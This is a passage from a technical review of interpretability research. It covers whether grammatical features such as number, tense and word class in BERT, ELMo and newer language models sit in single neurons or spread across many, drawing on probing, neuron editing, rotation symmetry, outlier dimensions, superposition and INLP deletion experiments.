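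The table also shows that a feature can be readable from a few neurons and still be present in many others. A random set of 250 neurons contains on average only about 11 of the best 35, but a probe retrained on such sets removed 70% of the uncertainty, compared with 81% for the full vector. Much of the information in the best 35 must therefore be available elsewhere too. So although 35 neurons are enough to read the feature, silencing them wouldn't necessarily delete it.

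### Number units in an LSTM

Stańczak and colleagues report that Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found two units in an LSTM language model that were largely responsible for matching verbs to their subjects in number. Lakretz and colleagues identified the units by silencing them and observing the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence of their role than a probe's accuracy.

The design of an LSTM makes such units possible. Each unit has a memory cell, which the network updates at every word by

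c_new = f · c_old + i · g,

where g is new content and f and i are gates, usually between 0 and 1. In *The dogs near the house bark*, a unit could store "plural" at *dogs*. If f stays close to 1 and i close to 0 during *near the house*, the cell keeps its value until the verb. The gates act on each cell separately, so one cell can carry number past an attractor such as *house* without interference from the others.

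Finding grammatical number in single LSTM memory cells doesn't conflict with a distributed code in BERT, which has no such cells. It may not conflict with one in ELMo either, although ELMo consists of LSTMs. In the version Peters and colleagues describe, each LSTM has 4,096 memory cells, and a linear map reduces their output to the 512 values that probes receive. A single cell that held grammatical number would usually affect many of those values.

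### Ranking neurons, and whether the model uses them

A quicker way to select neurons is to rank them by their weights in a single probe. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier for a linguistic property and treated the neurons with the largest weights as the most important. They also proposed a method that needs no labels, which finds neurons whose activity correlates across separately trained networks. In translation and language models, they found that information was distributed over many neurons but concentrated in the highest-ranked ones.

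A probe's weights are an imperfect guide to which neurons are important. A neuron whose values range from −0.1 to 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that ranges from −1 to 1 to have the same effect on the probe. If two neurons carry the same information, training may split the weight between them, so that both look less important. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues make the same objection and recommend choosing neurons by how well they predict the attribute.

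Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe a more general problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers usually test a ranking of neurons with the same probe that produced it, so high accuracy may reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons. To separate the two, they paired each probe with several rankings of multilingual BERT's neurons, including random and reversed ones. In roughly half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer they tested, one probe with a random or reversed ranking eventually beat the other probe with its own best ranking.

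The Gaussian probe often did better in these comparisons, but it was less selective than the linear probe, meaning that more of its accuracy came from memorising words. The linear probe did better with the first few neurons from the Gaussian probe's ranking than with the first few from its own, but its own ranking was better for larger sets.

Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether BERT uses the neurons that rankings select. They edited the vectors of words with the attribute and ran the remaining layers to see which word the model produced. A successful edit for tense would turn *makes* into *made*. Producing *make* or *prepared* would count as a failure, because *make* is not past tense and *prepared* is a different verb.

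Setting about 400 neurons to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually left the model's output unchanged. When the output did change, it usually became a common word such as *and*, and later meaningless punctuation. The output may have been this stable partly because the input had no masked words. The model only had to reproduce a word it had already seen, which is easier than choosing a verb form for a blank.

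Shifting the neurons' values worked much better. For a change from value z to value z′, Antverg and Belinkov replaced each selected neuron hⱼ with

hⱼ + αⱼ (qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z)),

where qⱼ(z) is the neuron's average over words with value z, and αⱼ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed the gender and kept the rest of the word in 37% of cases, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

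They compared the linear and Gaussian rankings with one that uses no probe and ranks neurons by how much their averages differ between values, largest first. The table shows the results for layer 12. Each entry gives the share of words that changed as intended, followed by the number of neurons at which the improvement levelled off.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
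| English tense | 51% / 60 | 41% / 120 | 46% / 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% / 150 | 16% / 140 | 40% / 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26% / 130 | 16% / 110 | 35% / 60 |

The ranking by averages usually worked best for editing and worst for probing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode an attribute only partly overlap with those the model uses for it.

But the editing test favours that ranking. The edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences. For an attribute with two values, edits using this ranking therefore tend to move the vector further than edits using the same number of neurons from the other rankings. The shifts are also large, up to eight times the average difference, so they may push vectors well outside their normal range. This affects the comparison between the linear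 and Gaussian rankings less, and there too the ranking that did better with a few neurons in probing did worse in most of the edits.

The three rankings partly agreed, since in every combination their top 100s shared more neurons than chance would predict. Some neurons also ranked highly in several languages. In layer 7, the ranking by averages placed 70 of the same neurons in the top 100 for number in both Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance. Stańczak and colleagues found significant overlap in the top 30 neurons for number among English, Russian, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Multilingual BERT thus seems to reuse particular neurons for the same attribute across languages, although no single neuron encodes the attribute alone.

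### Agreement in newer models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues searched for grammatical neurons in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are coordinates of the vectors that each layer passes to the next, so they correspond to the neurons in the BERT studies. They used BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In each pair, one sentence is correct and the other contains an error, as in *The dogs bark* and *The dogs barks*.

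For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of neurons (roughly 700 to 1,300 per model, across all layers) whose activity, ignoring its sign, was most reliably higher on sentences with one of the two labels than on those with the other. The selection was stable, with 63% to 95% of the neurons shared between separate runs on two halves of the sentence pairs, compared with about 1% when they randomly assigned the labels to correct sentences.

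Phenomena from two different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared 15% to 23% of their selected neurons. Agreement phenomena shared 6% to 8% with other phenomena. No neuron in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, so there was no sign of a general set of syntax neurons.

Some of the shared neurons may not be specific to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The neurons that responded to these swaps still had a 13% overlap with the agreement neurons, only slightly less than the overlap between some kinds of agreement.

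Silencing the selected 1% of neurons lowered accuracy in choosing the correct sentence by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. The selected neurons contribute to grammatical judgements, but most of the models kept much of this ability without them.

The method always returns the top 1% of neurons, however widely a feature is spread, so it can't show that a feature is confined to them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook more distributed representations and subspaces not aligned with neurons. Their results show that some neurons contribute more than others, as did the studies of BERT.

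### Feed-forward neurons

Several recent studies report that single feed-forward neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had believed. These neurons are not coordinates of the representation, so this finding need not contradict the results on BERT. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a feed-forward neuron computes an activation from the incoming vector, multiplies one fixed output vector by that activation, and adds the result to the representation.

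The output vector can have weight on every coordinate. In the three-neuron example from the introduction, *dog* is (1, −3, 5) and *dogs* is (3, −1, 5). Suppose a feed-forward neuron has the output vector (1, 1, 0) and an activation of 0 for singular nouns and 2 for plural nouns. It then turns the first vector into the second:

(1, −3, 5) + 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, −1, 5).

It does the same for *cat*, (−3, 1, 2), and *cats*, (−1, 3, 2). One feed-forward neuron controls number in this example, but reading number from the representation takes two coordinates, and in a real model it could take hundreds. BERT-base has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its 12 layers, and they all write into the same 768 coordinates. A feed-forward neuron can therefore have a clear role even if the feature it controls is distributed across the representation.

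The closest of these studies to grammar is by Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. A pre-activation is the weighted sum a feed-forward neuron computes before applying its activation function. Older models often used ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. Many newer ones use smoother functions such as SiLU,

SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a)),

which turns −1 into about −0.27, so negative values can carry information too.

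Kong and colleagues selected the neurons whose pre-activations deviated most from a bell curve, since these tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they set only the negative pre-activations of the top 1% of neurons in each layer to zero. Accuracy on two grammar tests fell sharply.

To check whether this was just general damage, they also silenced the neurons with distributions closest to a bell curve, adding more until the model was equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This control took 20% to 50% of the neurons but left grammar largely intact. It did more harm to other abilities, raising Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on eight tests of reasoning, comprehension and truthfulness by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the original silencing. The original silencing also made determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation especially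 hard to predict, but not nouns and verbs.

A small group of feed-forward neurons is thus unusually important for grammar in these models. Kong and colleagues selected the group by the shape of its values rather than by a linguistic feature, so the results don't link any single neuron to number or tense.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) makes a broader claim, based on examining the positive and negative activations of feed-forward neurons separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons in Qwen3 32B have one main function, often with minor related ones, and another 7% have two related functions. The estimate depends on how broadly one defines a function, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) specify that "neurons" means the hidden units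 of the feed-forward layers.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) support part of this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a model's activity using a few active features at a time.

A model can distribute a fact over many feed-forward neurons even when each neuron has a readable role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each feed-forward neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. A neuron can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. One in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word *John* both when a text calls for the name of the fourth Gospel's author and when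 it calls for the name of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

Larger models also need more active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many feed-forward neurons 23 models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

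## Theoretical reasons why features spread over many neurons

A few directions are enough to read word class from BERT, but those directions have weight on hundreds of neurons. The simplest explanation is that the next layer can read a feature equally well from any direction, and almost every direction in 768 dimensions has weight on many neurons. Another explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition probably matters less for common features such as number and tense.

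### The rotation argument

Suppose the next step of a network reads a vector h only through a linear map W, so that only Wh affects the output. Let Q be a rotation, a map that turns the whole space without changing any lengths, so that QᵀQ = I, the map that changes nothing. If we replace h with Qh and W with WQᵀ, the next step receives

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh,

exactly as before. A feature that lay along u now lies along Qu, and its value is the same, because (Qu)·(Qh) = u·h. It may involve more or fewer neurons, however. The two versions of the model make identical predictions, so the goal of predicting words gives no reason to prefer one that keeps number on a single neuron.

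*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) checks this in a small network. Rotating both the vectors and the next weights left the outputs the same to about 14 decimal places, but rotating only the vectors changed them.

In a transformer, each block also adds its output to the vector it reads, so the same Q must apply to every map that reads from or writes to that vector, from the word layer to the output layer. *ARO* (2026) describes this as an exact symmetry of transformers that normalise vectors only by dividing them by their overall size. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model of this kind. The rotation changed its prediction error by less than the difference between training runs with different random seeds.

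The symmetry shows that single neurons have no advantage, but a model that encodes grammatical number in one neuron would still be as good as any other. To conclude that features spread over many neurons, we also have to assume that training starts from random weights and treats all directions alike, which makes a feature's direction equally likely to point anywhere.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) offers evidence that the choice of axes is free in practice. Its models have 12 layers and 768 dimensions, like BERT-base, but process text from left to right. Oskin aligned two models trained from different random seeds by their output layers, then compared the axes along which their earlier layers represented concepts. These axes were about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated ones. When Oskin chose a set of axes at random and penalized departures from it during training, the models used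 those axes and performed just as well.

### A random direction in 768 dimensions

To draw a random direction, one can take 768 independent numbers from a bell curve centered at zero and rescale the list to length 1. The rescaled numbers are the weights, one per neuron. Their squares add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is usually about 3.3 times that, or 0.12, so its neuron accounts for only about 1.4% of the squared length.

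A convenient measure of spread is the effective number of neurons,

N = 1 / (u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + … + u_D⁴).

If k neurons have equal weight and the rest have zero, each nonzero weight is 1/√k, the sum of the fourth powers is k × 1/k² = 1/k, and N = k. The weights of a random direction roughly follow a bell curve centered at zero, so their average fourth power is about three times the square of their average square. The sum is therefore about 768 × 3/768² = 3/768, which gives N ≈ 256.

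| Neurons kept, largest weights first | Share of squared length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 35 | 26% |
| 256 | 82% |
| 512 | 98% |

Dropping the 256 neurons with the smallest weights thus removes only 2% of a random direction's squared length. For a random ten-dimensional subspace, it removes about 19%, because a neuron with little weight on one direction may have more on another. So it is unsurprising that BERT's tag probes could lose a third of their neurons with little harm.

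A feature that lies along a random direction can still be read from 35 neurons. Suppose singular and plural nouns form two round clouds whose centres are 8 standard deviations apart along a random direction. The best 35 neurons preserve √0.26 ≈ 0.51 of that distance, or about 4 standard deviations, and a probe trained on only those neurons still classifies 98% of the nouns correctly.

### What could favour single neurons

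Rotation changes a model's behaviour if some step treats each neuron separately. The gates in ELMo's LSTMs act on each memory cell separately. But a linear map lies between the cells and the outputs that probes receive, and rotating that map along with everything that reads from it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The gates therefore favour aligning features with single cells, but not with single neurons of the representation. The ELMo code in GluonNLP, a software library, is a small exception because it clips each output to a fixed range, though this matters only if values often reach the limit.

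BERT's layer normalisation acts directly on the representation. In the notation of Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, it computes

y = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and ⊙ multiplies neuron by neuron. Dividing by σ favours no direction, and subtracting μ singles out only the direction with equal weight on every neuron. The scale γ is different, because it lets the model strengthen or weaken one neuron by changing one weight.

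In GPT-2 and many later models, normalisation comes just before a linear map, which can absorb γ. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to prove that a rotated language model gives the same outputs. The rotation argument is only approximate for BERT, which normalises after each sublayer and carries the scaled vector forward, so the next map can't absorb γ. Unless all the entries of γ are equal, a rotated BERT would need a scaling that mixes neurons, which its design doesn't allow.

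The nonlinear functions inside feed-forward blocks act on each feed-forward neuron separately. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) added such a function to the hidden layer of small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, many features lined up with single hidden units. But in a feed-forward block, linear maps before and after the nonlinear function separate the feed-forward neurons from the neurons of the representation, so the function gives the representation's neurons no special role.

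The optimiser may favour some directions even if the finished network treats them all alike. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. On the first step, this makes every weight move by the same amount. For the gradient (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45°, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original axes. Plain gradient descent would move along the original (3, 1) direction in both cases.

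### Outlier dimensions

Some neurons in transformers have values far larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions among the 1,280 neurons of a typical layer in their 200-million-parameter model. They also measured kurtosis, which for numbers centred on zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If every feature had a random direction, the numbers in a word's vector would follow a bell curve. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were concentrated in particular neurons.

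Layer normalisation did not cause the outliers in that model, since they remained after the researchers replaced γ with a single scale for all neurons. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stored vectors and the layers that use them. It learned equally well, but the outliers now appeared along the layers' axes, and the stored vectors had a kurtosis of 3. The researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to the Adam optimiser by process of elimination.

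Two later experiments support them. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with a version of plain gradient descent. Kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam and stayed at about that value with gradient descent, which needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a variant of Adam that tracks gradient statistics along rotated axes almost eliminated the outliers.

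BERT has outliers too. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that neuron 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT-base's vectors. They traced this outlier to the vector that marks the first position in a text. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, developed no outliers when they trained it without position vectors, but it also barely learned to predict words, so this is weak evidence that position vectors cause the outliers.

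*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) raises the further objection that multilingual BERT has position vectors, yet no neuron stands out in its average representation. However, a neuron can matter even if its average value is unremarkable. Kovaleva and colleagues looked instead for neurons with extreme values of γ and β, and found three in multilingual BERT. Setting their γ and β to zero in every layer raised the model's loss from 1.93 to 6.92.

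In BERT-base, disabling two particular neurons changed 48 of the 110 million weights and raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random neurons raised it to 2.31. But BERT can learn to do without the two neurons. On a set of language tasks, disabling both after training for the task lowered scores by up to 44 points, while disabling them before training lowered scores by at most 3.

Researchers have linked these neurons to general properties of text more than to grammar. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the neurons that dominate the similarity between word vectors track position and punctuation. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight newer models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* and found 4 to 38 outliers in the last layer. In most of these models, the outliers made common words such as *the* more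 likely. A model can therefore have a few favoured neurons and still spread number and tense over hundreds of others.

### Superposition

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a plane. Their directions are 120° apart:

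w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two feature directions is −½. The model adds up the directions of the features that are present. A later step reads each feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction, then sets negative results to zero, as ReLU does.

| Features present | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
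| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is present alone is recovered exactly. If two features are present, they interfere, and each is recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the result is the same as if none were. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the vectors that contain at least one feature contain more than one. If each is present 50% of the time, 57% of those vectors do.

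Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. It kept all five when the features were rarely present. Networks without a nonlinear function never stored more features than dimensions. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), conditions are favourable for these arrangements when far fewer features are present at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features in total.

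Superposition need not spread a feature over many neurons. With 768 neurons, a model could hold 1,536 features on one neuron each by using positive values for one feature and negative values for another. Directions with equal weight on just two neurons, with either sign on each, number 4 × (768 × 767)/2 = 1,178,112. For n directions of length 1 in D dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total squared overlap,

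Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − D)/D,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different directions. The two-neuron directions reach this limit exactly. What wider spreading gains is evenness. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, but two of the two-neuron directions overlap by ½ if they share one neuron.

Neurons can respond to several features even without superposition. If two features each lie on their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular.

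### Common features such as number and tense

Every noun in English text is singular or plural, and every finite verb is past or present. Such features are far from sparse, and they affect many predictions. In the toy networks, features like these get their own dimensions, and superposition begins with less important features. BERT also has more than enough dimensions to represent word class, which takes up at most ten of its 768.

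Consistent with this, linear probes predicted word-class tags from BERT as well as neural networks did, which would be surprising if those features overlapped heavily with others. Shi and colleagues show that if two independent features share one dimension, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in either, however rare the features are, but a probe with ReLU explains nearly all of it when they are rare.

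How often a feature for grammatical number is active depends on how a model encodes number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) conclude in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that a small model, Pythia-70M, marks plural nouns and leaves singular ones largely unmarked. They found similar results in two larger models. Only about 30% of the words in newspaper text are nouns, so a plural mark would be absent from most words, which makes superposition more plausible. The mark would still be much more common than a feature for a particular person or place.

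Grammatical features also tend to occur together. The ending of *chases*, for instance, marks both singular number and present tense. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features are correlated, as in real text, models can arrange them so that interference helps recover them. Results from the toy networks with independent features therefore apply only partly to grammar.

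The rotation argument explains why grammatical number is spread over many neurons, and it doesn't assume sparsity. Overlap between number and other features, even if it exists, doesn't explain this.

### Predictions for ELMo and BERT

The two models and their layers differ in ways that could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | ELMo against BERT | Early against late layers | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
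| Rotation alone | Wide spread in both | No difference | Partly, in BERT |
| Favoured neurons | Stronger in BERT | Stronger in late layers | In BERT, for outliers |
| Superposition | More overlap in BERT | Unclear | No |

A random rotation alone would spread a feature in BERT-base over about 768/3 = 256 effective neurons. ELMo's forward and backward halves never mix, so each has its own rotation. A feature in one half should spread over about 512/3 ≈ 171 neurons, and a feature split equally between both over about 1,024/3 ≈ 341. Nobody seems to have compared these figures with measured directions for grammatical number or tense. In a rougher test on BERT-large, Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe for dependency trees was much less accurate without a rotation.

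The explanation predicts no trend with depth, but silencing neurons did more damage in BERT's layers 8 and 12 than in earlier layers. This doesn't clearly contradict the explanation, because if word classes lie closer together in late layers, losing the same share of a random direction would cause more errors there.

If per-neuron scaling favours certain neurons, the effect should be stronger in BERT than in ELMo, whose outputs have no such scaling, and it could build up over the layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found such a trend in BERT. Removing the most dominant neuron barely changed which word vectors were similar in layer 0, but in layer 11 the similarities after the removal explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. If grammatical information had also moved to the favoured neurons, probes should have needed fewer neurons in late layers, but the silencing results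 suggest the opposite.

Ethayarajh found that ELMo's vectors above the word layer point in similar directions, usually more so in higher layers. But the evidence doesn't show whether that shared direction lies on one neuron or is spread over all of them. Measuring kurtosis before and after a random rotation would distinguish the two cases.

If BERT-base and ELMo store equally many features, superposition should cause somewhat more overlap in BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions to ELMo's 1,024. Superposition could either increase or decrease with depth. BERT's word layer represents 30,000 word pieces, about 39 per dimension, but only one is present at each position, which is ideal for superposition. Later layers add features from the context, which gives them more to store, but more features are also present at once and can interfere with each other. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025)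 proposes a measure that could help compare layers. It estimates how many neurons a layer would need to hold its features without interference, and counts any excess over the layer's actual width as superposition.

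## Evidence from removing a subspace: what BERT stops being able to predict

Probes can read word class and grammatical number from a few directions in BERT's vectors. To find out whether BERT itself uses those directions, researchers delete them and check which predictions get worse. Hernandez and Andreas deleted three or four directions from the last layer. This weakened BERT's preference for the correct form of a noun or verb, but BERT still predicted nouns and verbs in the right places almost as often. Later studies with larger test sets and more controls also found that BERT uses word class and number. BERT makes little use of some other features that probes can read, such as where phrases begin and end.

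### How deleting a direction changes a prediction

A probe's linear map Π has one row for each direction it reads. These rows are usually not perpendicular, so subtracting the part of a vector along each row separately would subtract some of it twice. The first step is therefore to find perpendicular unit directions that span the same subspace. With these directions as the columns of a table V, null-space projection is the map

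N = I − VVᵀ,

where VVᵀr is the part of a vector r inside the subspace. The result satisfies ΠNr = 0 for every word, so the probe gives every word the same answer.

(Hernandez and Andreas write UUᵀ and call U the left singular vectors of Π. That is correct only if Π has one column per direction. In their notation it has one row per direction, and the formula needs the right singular vectors, V.)

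For a simple example, suppose the final vector at a masked verb is h = (2, 1, 1) and number lies along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output layer has the vectors (1, 0, 1) for *is*, (0, −1, 1) for *are* and (0, 0, 2) for *often*. Deleting the part of h along u gives

h − (h·u)u = (2, 1, 1) − (1.5, 1.5, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 1).

Each word's score is the dot product of its output vector with h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

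| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 3 | .71 | 1.5 | .27 |
| are | 0 | .04 | 1.5 | .27 |
| often | 2 | .26 | 2 | .45 |

The model no longer gives *is* a higher score than *are*. The output vectors of the two verbs differ by (1, 1, 0), which lies along u, so the projection removes the difference between their scores. Their average score is still 1.5, and the score of *often* is still 2.

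Even so, the total probability of the two verbs falls from .74 to .55, because softmax uses the exponentials of the scores, and e³ + e⁰ ≈ 21.1 is much larger than 2e^1.5 ≈ 9.0. A fall in the total probability of verbs therefore doesn't prove that a projection has removed the difference between verbs and other words.

*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes an extra layer in BERT's real output step, between the last vector and the output vectors. It includes a nonlinear function, GELU, which is a smooth version of ReLU. Because of this layer, deleting one contrast can also change the scores of unrelated words. The layer could also use nonlinear information about grammatical number that remains in other directions.

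### Deleting nounspace and verbspace

Hernandez and Andreas applied this method to the four-dimensional nounspace and the three-dimensional verbspace of BERT's last layer. They deleted one subspace at a time from the vector at a masked position and passed the result to BERT's output step without retraining.

The test sentences had a misleading noun between subject and verb, as in *The author that the senators hurt is okay*. The three suites of 13 items differed in the kind of phrase that contained the misleading noun. Each item had four versions, one for each combination of singular or plural subject and verb. In the example above, BERT should prefer *is* to *are* when the verb is masked, and *author* to *authors* when the subject is masked.

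Deleting nounspace consistently weakened BERT's preference for the correct subject and had little effect on its choice of verb. Deleting verbspace weakened its preference for the correct verb and had little effect on its choice of subject. Hernandez and Andreas also measured the total probability that BERT gave to nouns in the subject position and to verbs in the verb position. The last two rows give the results for subspaces computed with INLP, which deletes every direction that helps a linear classifier predict the label.

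| Deleted | Nouns as subject | Verbs as verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .85 | .54 |
| Nounspace | .82 | .52 |
| Verbspace | .85 | .50 |
| Nounspace, by INLP | .74 | .53 |
| Verbspace, by INLP | .82 | .38 |

The fall from .54 to .50 is small enough that softmax alone could explain it. Hernandez and Andreas conclude that the deletion affects only distinctions among kinds of noun or kinds of verb. But the probes that defined these subspaces were also trained to label all other words "N/A", so verbspace must contain some of the difference between verbs and other words. BERT could still predict verbs without verbspace, probably because other directions carry the same information. INLP deletes those directions too, which would explain the larger fall to .38.

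The sample is small. When the verb is masked, versions of an item that differ only in the verb become identical, which leaves 26 different contexts per suite and 78 in all. Hernandez and Andreas plot the change for each sentence but don't report the average change or how often BERT switched to the wrong form.

They also didn't try deleting random directions, but the two subspaces serve as controls for each other, since they are similar in size and each mainly affected its own kind of word. General damage to the vector would probably have affected both kinds of word. The experiment is good evidence that BERT's output depends on these directions, but weak evidence about how much. It also doesn't isolate grammatical number, because verbspace also covers tense and nounspace also separates proper nouns from common ones.

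### INLP and amnesic probing

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, or iterative null-space projection, to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. Delete the directions it reads from every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Continue until no classifier does better than always choosing the most common label.

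One round of removal is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry partial information about the same label. The directions found in each round are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so each round enlarges the removed subspace.

INLP hides a label only from linear classifiers. In a test on static word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. A small neural network could still tell them apart with 85% accuracy.

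*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They deleted a property from the last layer and measured how often BERT's top prediction was still the right word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that such a test shows whether a property matters to a model's behaviour, but not whether the property is enough to produce it.

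Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage. The second restores the deleted label information by attaching 32 learned numbers to the vector, with a different set for each label, and retraining the output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss came from removing that information.

These are their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

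| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| 45 fine word-class tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 12 coarse word-class tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

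Probe accuracy was a poor guide to what BERT used. The probe predicted phrase boundaries better than dependency labels, but BERT predicted words just as accurately after phrase-boundary information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last layer.

With the labels restored, accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse tags and 92.7% for fine tags, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels. Full recovery would be above 94%, because adding labels to the intact vectors and retraining also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. INLP must therefore have deleted much more than the dependency labels.

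In the masked version of the test, which is closer to BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% after INLP removed the coarse tags, and to 54.6% after random deletion. Restoring the tags raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original level, because the word class of a hidden word is partly new information to BERT. This recovery is therefore weaker evidence that INLP removed only the tags.

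For dependency labels, INLP produced 820 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Removing them reduced accuracy to 4.67%, exactly the same as removing random directions. In both cases, probably nothing was left of the vectors and BERT predicted the same word everywhere.

Removing the coarse tags affected some classes of word far more than others:

| Masked word | Accuracy before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
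| Conjunction | 78.0% | 4.3% |
| Determiner | 82.3% | 16.6% |
| Pronoun | 70.3% | 33.2% |
| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% |

English has few conjunctions and determiners, so knowing that a word belongs to one of these classes almost identifies it. A noun could still be any of thousands of words, and BERT has to choose among them by topic and meaning. After the deletion, BERT often replaced grammatical words with words with more content, such as *rotate* for *and*. It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of the 12,700 masked determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the deletion.

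### Mean projection and LEACE

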